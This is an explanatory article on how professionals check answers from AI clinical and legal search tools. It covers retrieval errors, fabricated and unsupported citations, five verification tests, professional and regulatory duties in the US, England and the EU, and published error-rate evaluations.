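# Human checking of AI-generated answers in clinical and legal search tools

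## What are AI answer tools, and what does a human check consist of?

An AI answer tool is software that answers a professional's question in writing, usually with citations, whereas an older search engine would return a list of documents. Doctors use such tools to look up treatments, drug doses and guidelines. Lawyers use them to find the law on a point and the cases that support it. Professional rules in both fields leave a person responsible for the result, so someone has to check the answer before it affects a patient, a client or a court. This person, the reviewer, can fail by accepting a wrong answer or by rejecting a right one.

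OpenEvidence is the medical tool with the best usage data. A clinician types a question in ordinary language, with patient details if needed, and gets back a summary of the research and a linked reference list. In *OpenEvidence*, a librarians' review of the product, Martyniuk and McNeil (2026) report that verified health professionals in the United States and Canada use it free, that advertising pays for it, and that the company has licensing deals with the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the JAMA Network and Cochrane, among others. Each reply is machine-written prose with its sources underneath, although the company's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, points to those sources and calls the product a search engine.

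UpToDate Expert AI, launched in September 2025 (Wolters Kluwer, 2025), has a narrower base because it draws only on UpToDate, a reference work written and peer-reviewed by medical experts. UpToDate has more than 3 million clinician users, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer jumps into the AI market*. Someone checking an UpToDate answer can turn to an article in which a specialist has already weighed the studies, while an OpenEvidence answer can rest directly on individual papers that nobody has weighed for the reader.

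In law, the two large research companies sell the best-known products. Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw database, sells CoCounsel, and LexisNexis sells Lexis+ AI.

Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that OpenEvidence had 703,265 monthly active users in June 2026, up from 355 in January 2024, all of them American physicians, physician assistants or nurse practitioners. The underlying study was published in the medical journal *JAMA*, and three of its authors work for OpenEvidence. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 39% of physicians use AI summaries of research and standards of care in their practice, up from 13% in 2024.

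The figures for legal tools are a less reliable measure of use. *Which AI Product Is Most Popular Among Law Firms?* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports an International Legal Technology Association survey of more than 500 firms, in which 44% were using or exploring CoCounsel and 26% Lexis+ AI. These are percentages of firms, so a firm where three lawyers are trying a tool counts as much as one that has given it to everybody. The nearest figure for individuals comes from 8am's *2026 Legal Industry Report* (2026), in which 42% of 1,300 respondents said they use legal-specific AI tools at work, a category wider than answer tools.

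### How a tool produces an answer, and where it goes wrong

These products rely on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents and a language model writes an answer from them. A language model is the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Without retrieved documents, it composes text from patterns learned in training and can produce a plausible but false date or case name. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) compares RAG to an open-book exam. Its examples, from tests of legal tools as they stood in 2024, show that retrieving documents does not always help the model answer correctly.

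A tool's answer can be flawed because the question contains a mistake or leaves out relevant details. In one test, a query contained the false premise that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had not joined the Supreme Court decision legalising same-sex marriage. Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product, did not correct the mistake and added more false information about the case. Martyniuk and McNeil found that OpenEvidence tends to assume the user is an American practitioner unless the user specifies otherwise.

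Next the software searches for documents, usually by looking for text that resembles the question. This method is unreliable in law because a passage with the right words may come from the wrong state or decade. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, it returned a real case in which another judge wrote the opinion.

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, had eighteen medical experts grade every stage of a standard RAG system on 200 questions. On average, only 21.8% of the 16 top-ranked passages for each question were relevant, and for 31% of the questions, none were. The results are good evidence of where errors enter the system. They are poor evidence of how often today's products make errors, because the team chose its own search component and used GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B,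 which newer models have long overtaken.

The system then has to select which search results to use. GPT-4o cited only 48.5% of the relevant passages that the search retrieved, and more than half of the retrieved passages it cited were irrelevant. So an answer can leave out a fact even after the software has found it.

The model then writes the answer, and it can misread a passage or mix it with outdated knowledge from training. Lexis+ AI answered one question with the "undue burden" test for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It cited a different case, real and still valid, that described *Casey*. Retrieval can also make a model leave things out. When the search had missed the necessary evidence, Llama's answers covered 39.4% of the essential facts, compared with 46.7% when the same model answered those questions without documents.

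Last, the tool attaches citations. Some point to the retrieved passages, but the model may also supply others. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 11.1% of GPT-4o's references and 34.5% of Llama's matched nothing that the search had returned. The researchers checked a subset of these unmatched references by hand and could not confirm that 13.3% of GPT-4o's and 77.2% of Llama's existed. A fabricated source is a cited case, article or quotation that does not exist. One of the Westlaw answers in the legal test included a fabricated paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules. An unsupported citation, which is harder to spot, cites a real source for something it does not contain.

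Better engineering helps with some of this. Kim and colleagues rewrote the search queries and filtered out irrelevant passages, and average accuracy on medical exam questions rose above that of standard RAG for all nine models they tried. But the two strongest models did no better with this improved version than without any documents. If that pattern holds, the documents retrieved for a very capable model help the reviewer, who can check the answer against them, more than they improve the answer.

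### The five tests

Verification means comparing the claims in an answer with the cited sources and with independent evidence. Magesh and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated if it contains a false statement or cites a source that does not support the claim. They point out that to catch both problems, a user has to open the reference, read it, judge its authority and compare it with the claim. This work checks whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is current and authoritative. The user also has to check whether the answer leaves out something important and whether it applies to this patient or case, which no citation can establish.

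Two invented questions show how the tests differ. A family doctor in Toronto asks how often a 27-year-old woman needs cervical screening. The reply is a Pap test every three years, with citations to an American guideline and a study that followed a large group of women. A lawyer asks whether a homeowner can still sue a roofer over a leak that appeared seven years after the work. The reply is yes, because the state's six-year time limit starts only when the owner discovers the defect, with citations to the statute and an appeals-court ruling.

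**Does the source exist?** The doctor clicks both links and they open. The lawyer finds the statute and the ruling in the database. This is the quickest test, and at least OpenEvidence does well on it. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) checked 4,979 citations and confirmed none as fabricated, but did not assess whether the references supported the clinical claims. LexisNexis has advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which Magesh and colleagues accept only in the narrow sense that the links lead to real documents. They note that a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* on every query would also be hallucination-free by that standard.

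**Does it support the claim?** The doctor opens the study and sees that every participant was 30 or older, so it has no bearing on a 27-year-old woman. The guideline does give the three-year interval, so the claim stands with one fewer citation. The lawyer finds that the sentence about discovery is the court's summary of the homeowner's argument, and that the court decided the case on another ground. But under the statute, the time limit does run from discovery. Such errors persist in products that no longer invent references. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 early studies, found mistakes of interpretation alongside accurate citations.

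An answer can be true even when the source it cites doesn't support it. Magesh and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a reply that the Constitution protects same-sex marriage, with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, the case about police warnings. The reply states the law correctly but cites an irrelevant case. A reviewer who rejected the conclusion because of the citation would be rejecting a correct answer.

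**Is it current and authoritative?** The body that issued the doctor's guideline has since published a new edition that prefers a different test. The lawyer finds that the legislature has cut the time limit from six years to four. Lawyers can also check a case with a citator, which lists what later courts have done to it. But looking up only the cited case would not have revealed the problem in the *Casey* answer, because that case had not been overturned. The reviewer had to notice that the rule in it came from somewhere else.

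**Is anything important missing?** I̶t is the hardest of the five, since there is nothing to click on.

To count omissions, Kim and colleagues first had to list the facts that an adequate answer to each of 200 questions needs. The list had 1,924 facts, or nearly ten per question. A working reviewer has no such list and relies on what they already know. The doctor has to remember, unprompted, that people with weakened immune systems need more frequent screening. The lawyer has to know that many states also set an outer deadline that runs from the day the work was finished, regardless of when the defect was discovered. If this state's deadline is eight years, the client can still sue but has less than a year to do it.

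Gaps like these are errors of omission, in which an answer or plan leaves out something necessary. The obsolete six-year limit is an error of commission, in which an answer or plan includes something wrong. Reviewers often work outside their own field, where they are likely to miss omissions. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports that in the *JAMA* study, between 35% and 88% of questions, depending on the specialty, fell outside the clinician's own area.

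**Does it apply here?** The doctor's patient has a transplanted kidney and takes drugs that suppress her immune system, so the missing exception applies to her. She also lives in Ontario, which runs its own screening programme. The homeowner's contract sends disputes to arbitration, so a lawsuit may be the wrong route. The software could take these facts into account only if somebody had typed them in. Even a sound general recommendation can be wrong for a particular person. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) quotes Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician who likes OpenEvidence, as saying it would be "crazy" to follow every one of its recommendations for every patient.

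The doctor should set the answer aside. The lawyer can keep the "yes", with a shorter time limit, a hard deadline and a warning about arbitration.

### Relying on the answer, and the reviewer's place

Human checking aims for what researchers call appropriate reliance, which means accepting an answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output without enough scrutiny, even when other evidence contradicts it. Fluency, meaning how easily a text reads and how confident it sounds, is a poor basis for judging an answer, because a sentence that gives an obsolete time limit can read as well as a correct one.

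Two quantities describe how well a check works. The detection rate is the share of errors in AI answers that the reviewer catches, and the residual error is the share of answers that are still wrong after the review. A reviewer can have a high detection rate and still leave a high residual error by replacing right answers with wrong ones. Suppose that 10 answers in 100 are wrong and the reviewer catches and corrects 7 of them. The detection rate is 70%, and 3 errors remain. If the reviewer also replaces 5 of the 90 right answers with wrong ones, the total rises to 8, only 2 fewer than before the check. In symbols, with *e* for the tool's error rate, *d* for the detection rate and *w* for the share of right answers that the reviewer replaces with wrong ones, the residual error is *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*w*. When the tool is usually right, *w* applies to far more answers than *d* does, so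 even a small *w* can cancel much of the benefit of catching errors.

Human checks also differ in whether someone reviews every answer. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each output before it takes effect, as the Toronto doctor does. With a human on the loop, a person monitors or audits the system without reviewing every output. For example, a senior lawyer might review a sample of fifty of a firm's answers each month. Marketing language blurs the distinction. On its *UpToDate Expert AI* page, Wolters Kluwer promises that answers trace back to an "expert-in-the-loop" and that experts review all user feedback. Because feedback arrives after the answer has gone out, the experts who review it are on the loop, and the person in the loop is the clinician who asked the question.

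In the sections that follow, an "error of omission" always means that an answer or plan leaves out something it should include. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use "omission error" for a person's failure to notice a problem because the machine did not flag it. The screening example contains both kinds. The answer leaves out the exception for weakened immune systems, and a doctor who doesn't think of the exception because the answer omitted it has made an omission error in the human-factors sense.

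## Why do medicine and law require a person to check the answer?

The duty to check an AI answer comes mostly from rules that predate these tools. Lawyers owe their clients competent work and owe the court honesty, and physicians owe their patients competent care, whatever sources they use. Newer rules on medical software and AI apply mainly to manufacturers and concern whether a product gives users a fair chance to check its output.

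### The lawyer's duty

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which the states adapt into binding rules. Model Rule 1.1 requires competent representation, meaning the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that the matter reasonably needs. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the ABA's ethics committee warned that a lawyer who relies on a generative AI tool's output without an appropriate degree of independent verification could breach this rule.

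In the committee's view, how much checking is appropriate depends on the tool and the task, and a full check is not always needed. A lawyer who wants summaries of a large set of contracts may check the tool's summaries of a few against the documents and, if they are accurate, rely on it for the rest. For most of the contracts, that lawyer is on the loop rather than in it. The committee would also accept less checking of tools made for legal work, particularly ones the lawyer knows from experience. Courts may be stricter. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, removed a lawyer from a case over false quotations in briefs drafted with CoCounsel, and warned that lawyers must know how a tool can go wrong even when a trusted legal publisher sells it.

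A lawyer may have an assistant open the links and compare the quotations, but the lawyer remains responsible for the result. Under Model Rule 5.3, lawyers who manage or supervise nonlawyers must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the work meets the lawyer's own professional obligations.

Court rules also create a duty owed to the judge. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who files a paper in a federal civil case certifies that its legal arguments have support in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. They certify this only to the best of their knowledge and belief after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". A lawyer who searched properly has therefore complied even if they got the law wrong, but a lawyer who pasted a citation from an AI answer without opening the case can't show that they made an inquiry.

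Florida's new rule is stricter as written. The Supreme Court of Florida (2026), in *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515*, changed what people represent to a court when they sign a filing. Since 15 June 2026, each signer, with or without a law licence, represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". Under an older clause, signers also represent that the document has good grounds, but only to the best of their knowledge, information and belief. The clause on authorities has no such limit. Read literally, it means that a careful lawyer who cites an authority wrongly by honest mistake has made a false representation. But judges can decide whether to impose sanctions, and must first give the signer notice and a chance to be heard.

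The court did not define "accurately cited". The phrase could cover only the case's name, reference number and any quotation, or it could also cover whether the case supports the point. The lawyer in the leaking-roof example, who cites an appeals court for a sentence that only summarised the homeowner's argument, might pass on the narrow reading but would fail on the broad one. Neither reading covers the outer deadline that the answer left out, so the client has to rely on the general duty of competence for that.

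In its commentary, the court explained that it mainly wanted one statewide rule to replace varied local orders that required filers to disclose their use of AI and certify accuracy. On the same day, it barred Florida's courts from imposing such requirements. According to Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements*, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, made a similar proposal in February 2026. Lawyers would not have to declare AI use in written arguments if a named lawyer took professional responsibility for them. For trial witness statements, however, lawyers would declare that they had not used AI to prepare them. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI in preparing court documents* lists the interim report containing this proposal but no final report.

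In *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the leading English authority, the High Court held that lawyers who use AI for legal research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before using them to advise a client or address a court. The sources the judges named are the government's database of legislation, the National Archives' collection of judgments, the official Law Reports and the databases of reputable legal publishers. Those publishers now also sell AI answer tools, so a lawyer who uses Lexis+ AI would presumably meet the duty by reading the judgment in the Lexis database rather than by having the tool check its own answer.

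The duty also covers lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, which the judges compared to relying on a trainee's work. Carelessness alone is not contempt of court, because contempt requires that the lawyer know the material is false or lack an honest belief that it is true. But a lawyer who puts false citations before a court can expect a referral to the regulator, and the judges thought a public reprimand alone would be enough only in exceptional cases.

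One of the filings in *Ayinde* also shows why checking only that sources exist is not enough. Besides citing a case that did not exist, the barrister wrote that the Housing Act required the council to provide temporary accommodation during a review. The relevant section exists, but it says only that the council "may" do so.

### The physician's duty, and the software exemption

Medicine has no counterpart to Florida's clause. If a physician relies on a wrong answer, the test for malpractice is still whether a reasonably competent colleague would have given the same care in the same circumstances. An AI answer is a source the physician consulted, like a textbook, and following it is not in itself a defence. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American physicians, advised in 2024 that a physician who follows an AI recommendation should be able to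 explain why, even if the patient does well.

American device law approaches the check from the manufacturer's side. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can be one. But in 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. Under section 360j(o) of title 21 of the U.S. Code, a function is exempt if it meets four conditions:

- It does not process medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory tests or sensors.
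- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient details, studies or guidelines.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
- Its maker intends it to let the professional "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, and so not rely primarily on it.

The FDA explains how it reads these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance dated 29 January. According to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), this guidance replaced a version issued on 6 January, which had replaced one from 2022. To meet the condition on independent review, the FDA recommends that makers describe who the software is for, what information it needs, how it works, what data it is based on and how it performed in validation studies. The output should also show the clinician any missing or unexpected data for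 the individual patient.

The FDA gives two examples of software that ranks drugs by analysing a database of clinical studies. It treats the cancer version as exempt because the clinician can see the full reports, how the developers chose the studies, and which ones best match the patient. It treats the depression version as a device because the full reports are unavailable and nothing identifies the best-matching studies. An answer tool that cites a paper the clinician can't open raises a similar problem, though the FDA does not discuss that case.

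Some decisions leave no time for a review. The FDA does not accept that a clinician can independently review advice on a critical, time-sensitive task, partly because of automation bias, since people rely more on a suggestion when they have to act at once. It is willing not to regulate software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble, but it regulates the same software if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

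The 2026 revision also made the condition on review more important. *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, from the consultancy Hardian Health, points out that the FDA relaxed its objection to software that gives a single recommendation. The agency now plans not to enforce device requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A clinician who sees only one option has to think of the alternatives unaided.

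The exemption's weakness is that it depends on what the maker intends rather than on what clinicians do. A tool with excellent links to its sources can stay exempt even if nobody ever clicks on them. However, Congress let the FDA regulate exempt software if the agency finds that serious harm to health is reasonably likely. In deciding this, the FDA must consider whether clinicians have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the advice.

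### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the maker to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on the system, which the article calls automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

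Whether the Act classifies a legal tool as high-risk depends on its intended user. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes systems meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. It doesn't cover a research tool for a private lawyer, who is not a judicial authority. This is probably because the judge decides the case, while a lawyer's error can still be caught by an opponent or the judge. That scrutiny gives some protection in court, but it doesn't protect a client who acts on legal advice without going to court.

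General chatbots are a harder case. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the European Commission's draft guidelines as presuming that a broadly marketed, multi-purpose system has high-risk purposes unless its provider clearly and consistently excludes them. The firm lists legal research among the advertised uses that relate to Annex III, and doubts that a line in the terms of service would be enough to exclude them. In its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), the Commission notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

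Medical tools usually count as high-risk under Article 6(1) of the Act, which covers software that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and must be assessed by an outside body before sale. *Balancing Innovation and Control* (Bignami, Russo and colleagues, 2025) is therefore too broad in stating that the Act classifies medical AI as high-risk. The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that a political agreement of May 2026 settled a dispute by confirming that the high-risk rules apply to AI medical devices, which already have their own regulations. A tool that only searches and summarises literature may not be a device, but one that recommends treatment for a particular patient probably is. Annex III separately covers a few health uses, including the triage of emergency patients.

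Europe and the United States treat human review differently. In the United States, the prospect of independent review helps exempt software from medical device regulation. In Europe, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's reading of the draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is classed as high-risk, but high-risk systems must include it.

These rules are not yet binding. Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, which include medical devices. Until then, a European hospital or court that wants its staff to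 check AI answers has to rely on professional duties and its own policies.

### Four reasons for the check

Lawmakers and judges give several reasons for these rules, often together: errors are harmful, the question put to the tool leaves out context, someone must be accountable, and the people affected are owed an explanation. These reasons do not all support the same kind of check, and some are more likely than others to still apply if the software improves.

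The most obvious reason is the harm that errors can do. A wrong dose can injure a patient, and a missed deadline can end a legal claim for good. But this justifies a human check only to the extent that the check reduces the errors left in the tool's answers. The checker also doesn't have to be a person, since software that looks up every citation in a database could catch most fabricated sources. The FDA's approach to emergencies, where a mistake may do the most harm, is consistent with this view. The agency does not rely on the clinician's review in those cases and keeps the software under its own oversight.

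The need for context is a better argument for requiring a person, at least for now. The Toronto doctor knew about the kidney transplant, which the software had no information about. In its guidance, the FDA expects clinicians to combine a recommendation with other information they have about the patient. The argument weakens as software gets access to more information. A tool connected to the medical record would find the transplant, and a better tool might ask the user about such details. It would still miss what nobody wrote down, such as a patient's fear of surgery or a client's wish to stay on good terms with the roofer. A senior lawyer who signs a brief without having met the client may have no more context than the software, so the argument supports a check by the person closest to the case, whatever their rank.

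The demand that someone be answerable depends less on accuracy. A regulator can strike off a lawyer or suspend a physician, but it cannot discipline a language model. Even if a tool made fewer mistakes than any human, an injured patient would still want someone to answer for the injury. But a person or organization can be answerable for work they never checked. A hospital can owe compensation for a nurse's mistake that no manager saw, and a software company could in principle answer for its product in the same way. Making the reviewer answerable encourages checking indirectly, by giving that person something to lose. It does not establish that the reviewer is the right person to hold liable or is able to find the error.

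Giving reasons requires more of the reviewer than any of the other duties. Patients need to know the main risks and alternatives before they consent to treatment. Under Model Rule 1.4, lawyers must explain matters well enough for a client to make informed decisions. Judges explain their rulings so that the losing side can appeal. Article 86 of the AI Act will give people a right to an explanation when certain high-risk systems play a part in decisions that significantly affect them. An answer tool supplies reasons with citations, but a professional who has not read the sources can only repeat those reasons and will be unable to answer a patient's first follow-up question.

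This duty also explains why a right answer with a bad citation, like the one that cited *Miranda v. Arizona* for same-sex marriage, still needs correcting. A judge who copied it into a ruling would give the parties a worthless explanation. The conclusion can stay, but it needs the proper authority. The duty is strongest when someone decides about another person's rights or body, and much weaker when a lawyer looks up a filing fee.

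### Who takes the blame

A serious objection to these rules is that they take a competent check for granted and then punish the person who fails to carry it out. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide it. He argues that the policies make matters worse, because they lend legitimacy to flawed systems and let vendors and agency leaders shift responsibility to front-line staff. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting it.

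In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the title term for the person at the end of this chain, a human operator who absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technology and the organisations behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447, where much of the blame fell on operators who had only partial control over a complex automated system.

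The American software exemption fits this description uncomfortably well. The maker can avoid device regulation by providing links and a plain-language account of the method. If the clinician then misses an error, the clinician is the first to face a malpractice claim. The hospital may have bought the tool to save time and used that time to see more patients.

How fair the blame is depends on the error, though. Elish's pilots had only minutes to respond, and their instruments were confusing. A lawyer with a suspicious citation usually has days, and can find out in a minute from a database whether the case exists, so it is hard to see one who didn't check as a victim of the technology. But a reviewer working outside their own field may have no way to notice an omission. Florida's strict rule is easier to defend because it covers the errors a signer can most easily catch. A rule that held reviewers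 strictly liable for every omission would be much closer to what Elish describes.

Some rules also make leaders and organisations share the responsibility. In *Ayinde*, the High Court of Justice called on heads of chambers, managing partners and regulators to take practical measures, and warned that courts will ask in future cases whether leaders met this responsibility. Under Rule 11, a law firm normally shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations. Article 26 of the AI Act comes closest to Green's demand because it requires the organisation to appoint competent overseers and support them, but it does not require anyone to show that those overseers catch errors. None of the American rules for lawyers mention the vendor, who decides how the software searches and what it leaves out.

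The usual defence of reviewer liability is that it gives people a reason to check. Checking takes time, usually finds no errors, and is easy to put off, so a lawyer who could blame the software would have less reason to read the cited case. Economists who study accident law add that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. That is plausibly the lawyer who signs the filing when a case is fabricated, but when a search engine regularly misses relevant evidence, it is the company that built it, which can fix the fault once for all its users. The economic argument therefore supports liability for both the lawyer and the vendor.

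The effect of the threat of sanctions is hard to measure. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a database that listed 1,058 American cases of improper AI use in court filings by the start of June 2026, three years after the first well-known sanctions. Lawyers were responsible for about 40% of them. Fear of punishment has not been enough to prevent misuse. But AI use grew enormously over the same period, and the database cannot include lawyers who looked up a cited case because they had read about someone else's fine.

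Liability also does little to prevent the opposite failure, rejecting correct answers. In medicine the incentives are at least mixed, since a physician who rejects good advice may harm the patient and face a claim for it. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer tested how lay people would judge such cases in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), with about 2,000 American adults as mock jurors. When the AI had advised standard treatment, participants judged a physician more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had advised something unusual, rejecting the advice did not protect the physician in the same way. The participants read short scenarios, without the expert witnesses and deliberation of a real trial, but the results give some reason to doubt that a physician is always safer ignoring the software.

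The rules on court filings contain no such counterweight for lawyers. A judge can see a false citation in a brief but not a sound argument that a nervous lawyer removed. Under Florida's clause, a lawyer who has doubts about a genuine, helpful case and no time to resolve them is safest leaving it out.

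## How often are the answers wrong, and which errors must the reviewer catch?

Published tests of clinical and legal search tools report different error rates, partly because they count different things as errors. In the best-known legal test, a sixth to a third of the answers contained something false or cited a source that did not support the claim, though the test covered 2024 products. In medicine, the main evaluations of 2026 reach conflicting conclusions about whether specialised clinical tools do better or worse than general chatbots.

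### The legal tests

In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues ran the first systematic test of commercial legal research tools. They publicly registered their 202 questions before starting, so that they could not later pick questions to make a product look bad. Eighty were general research questions, including 20 from a bar exam course. Seventy concerned law that varies by place or date, such as points on which federal appeals courts disagree. Thirty asked for plain facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 rested on a false premise, such as a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach someone's solar panels.

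The researchers graded every answer by hand. They called an answer accurate if it was true and cited sources that supported it. They called it hallucinated if it made a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. They called it incomplete if the tool refused to answer, did not address the question or gave no sources for its main claims. Another grader, who had not seen the first grades, regraded 48 of the answers and agreed on 85% of them.

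| Product (2024 version) | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

GPT-4, answering without a database, hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*, a review of studies up to late 2025. The legal products hallucinated less often than this general model from the same period, but their rates are higher when incomplete answers are excluded. Of the remaining answers, which were either accurate or hallucinated, about one in five from Lexis+ AI was hallucinated, as were more than two in five from each of the two Thomson Reuters products. Ask Practical Law AI had a low rate in the table mainly because it rarely gave a full answer.

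The grading rules affect what these figures mean for a reviewer. One false statement made the whole answer count as hallucinated, which put Westlaw at a disadvantage because its answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219. The hallucinated group also includes both false answers and true ones that cite the wrong source. An answer that was right as far as it went counted as correct even if it did not fully address the question, so the legal error rates leave out many omissions. For example, an answer that gave the homeowner the right time limit for suing the roofer but left out the outer deadline could have counted as correct.

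The vendors had reasons to dispute the results. Thomson Reuters denied three requests for access to its main Westlaw tool and granted it only after the first results came out, so those results covered only its narrower product, Ask Practical Law AI. That tool searches only articles by the company's own lawyers, which explains many of its refusals. LexisNexis released a second version after the test and said that its "promise is not perfection", only that its linked citations are free of hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues concede that their questions were harder than a lawyer's usual mix, which only the vendors know. They chose hard questions because those most need research. The 17% and 33% figures are therefore not the chance that an answer a lawyer gets today is wrong.

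A newer test found higher accuracy. In July 2025, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, tested ChatGPT and three smaller legal tools (Alexi, Midpage and Counsel Stack). LLRX reports that the legal tools were 78% to 81% accurate and that ChatGPT with web search was 80% accurate. A comparison group of lawyers scored 69%. Westlaw and Lexis+ AI did not take part, and the questions and scoring differed from those of the 2024 test, so the rise from 65% to about 80% does not measure how much any one product improved. The results suggest that a good general model with web search had become about as accurate as specialised legal software on this kind of question. The lawyers' lower score also suggests that a reviewer who overrules a tool on instinct may replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

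Accuracy fell by 14 percentage points when Vals asked for surveys of the law in all fifty states. Other studies in the same review found similar problems. In *Place Matters* (2025), Damian Curran and colleagues gave three general models the same legal situations and found hallucinations in 45% of answers about Los Angeles, 55% about London and 61% about Sydney. Those models and rates are long out of date, but the pattern is more likely to last because a small jurisdiction has less published law for a model to learn from or a search to find. Recent changes in the law also cause errors. On an administrative law exam, OpenAI's o3 model applied a doctrine that the Supreme Court had overruled the month after the model's training data ended.

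### What the legal errors look like

In the errors that Magesh and colleagues describe in detail, the answer often cites a real case but gets it wrong, and rarely cites an invented one. A Westlaw answer cited *Robers v. United States* for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has had part of the money returned, but the Supreme Court held the opposite in that case. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against sleeping on state land as if it were in force, and cited the decision in which the state's highest court struck it down.

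Other answers confused who did what in a case. One Westlaw answer reported that an appeals court had found a federal statute unconstitutional, when the defendant had argued this and the court had rejected the argument. Another answer said that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the United States Supreme Court on a question of federal law. Any American lawyer should notice, without opening a link, that this is impossible. But the mistake about the appeals court reads like an ordinary report of a ruling, so only someone who opens the case will find it.

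A reviewer who opens every cited source can still miss an error in a sentence that has no citation. The Westlaw tool often stated a rule from an overruled case without citing that case. The researchers suspect that the software added citations in a second step and left out any case that Westlaw's own citator had flagged as bad law. If so, a feature meant to keep out bad citations also removed the reviewer's best clue that the rule was no longer valid. Uncited sentences therefore need checking first.

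Magesh and colleagues also looked for the causes of each hallucination by comparing the answer with the documents the search had returned. A hallucination could have more than one cause. For Lexis+ AI, the most common was a poor search, which contributed to 47% of its hallucinations. For Westlaw, poor searches contributed to only 20%, but faulty reasoning about the documents contributed to 61%. A reviewer can usually catch a misreading of the right case by reading that case, but has to find the right case if the search missed it. A third cause, law from the wrong place, court or period, contributed to between 23% and 38% of hallucinations, depending on the product. With this kind of error, the cited case may fully support the answer's claim but not apply.

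Agreement with a user's mistaken premise was a minor cause of errors in this test, although LLRX treats it as one of the most dangerous patterns in AI answers. It contributed to at most 6% of any product's hallucinations, and Lexis+ AI and Westlaw often corrected the false premises. Asking neutral questions is still sensible, but it would have prevented few of these errors.

### Three medical evaluations

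The medical studies reach conflicting conclusions about which tools are best. In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They used 500 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam and 500 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations. For HealthBench, a grader awards points for each item on a checklist of what a good response should contain. *Nature Medicine* published an expanded version of the study, with newer general models, in June 2026.

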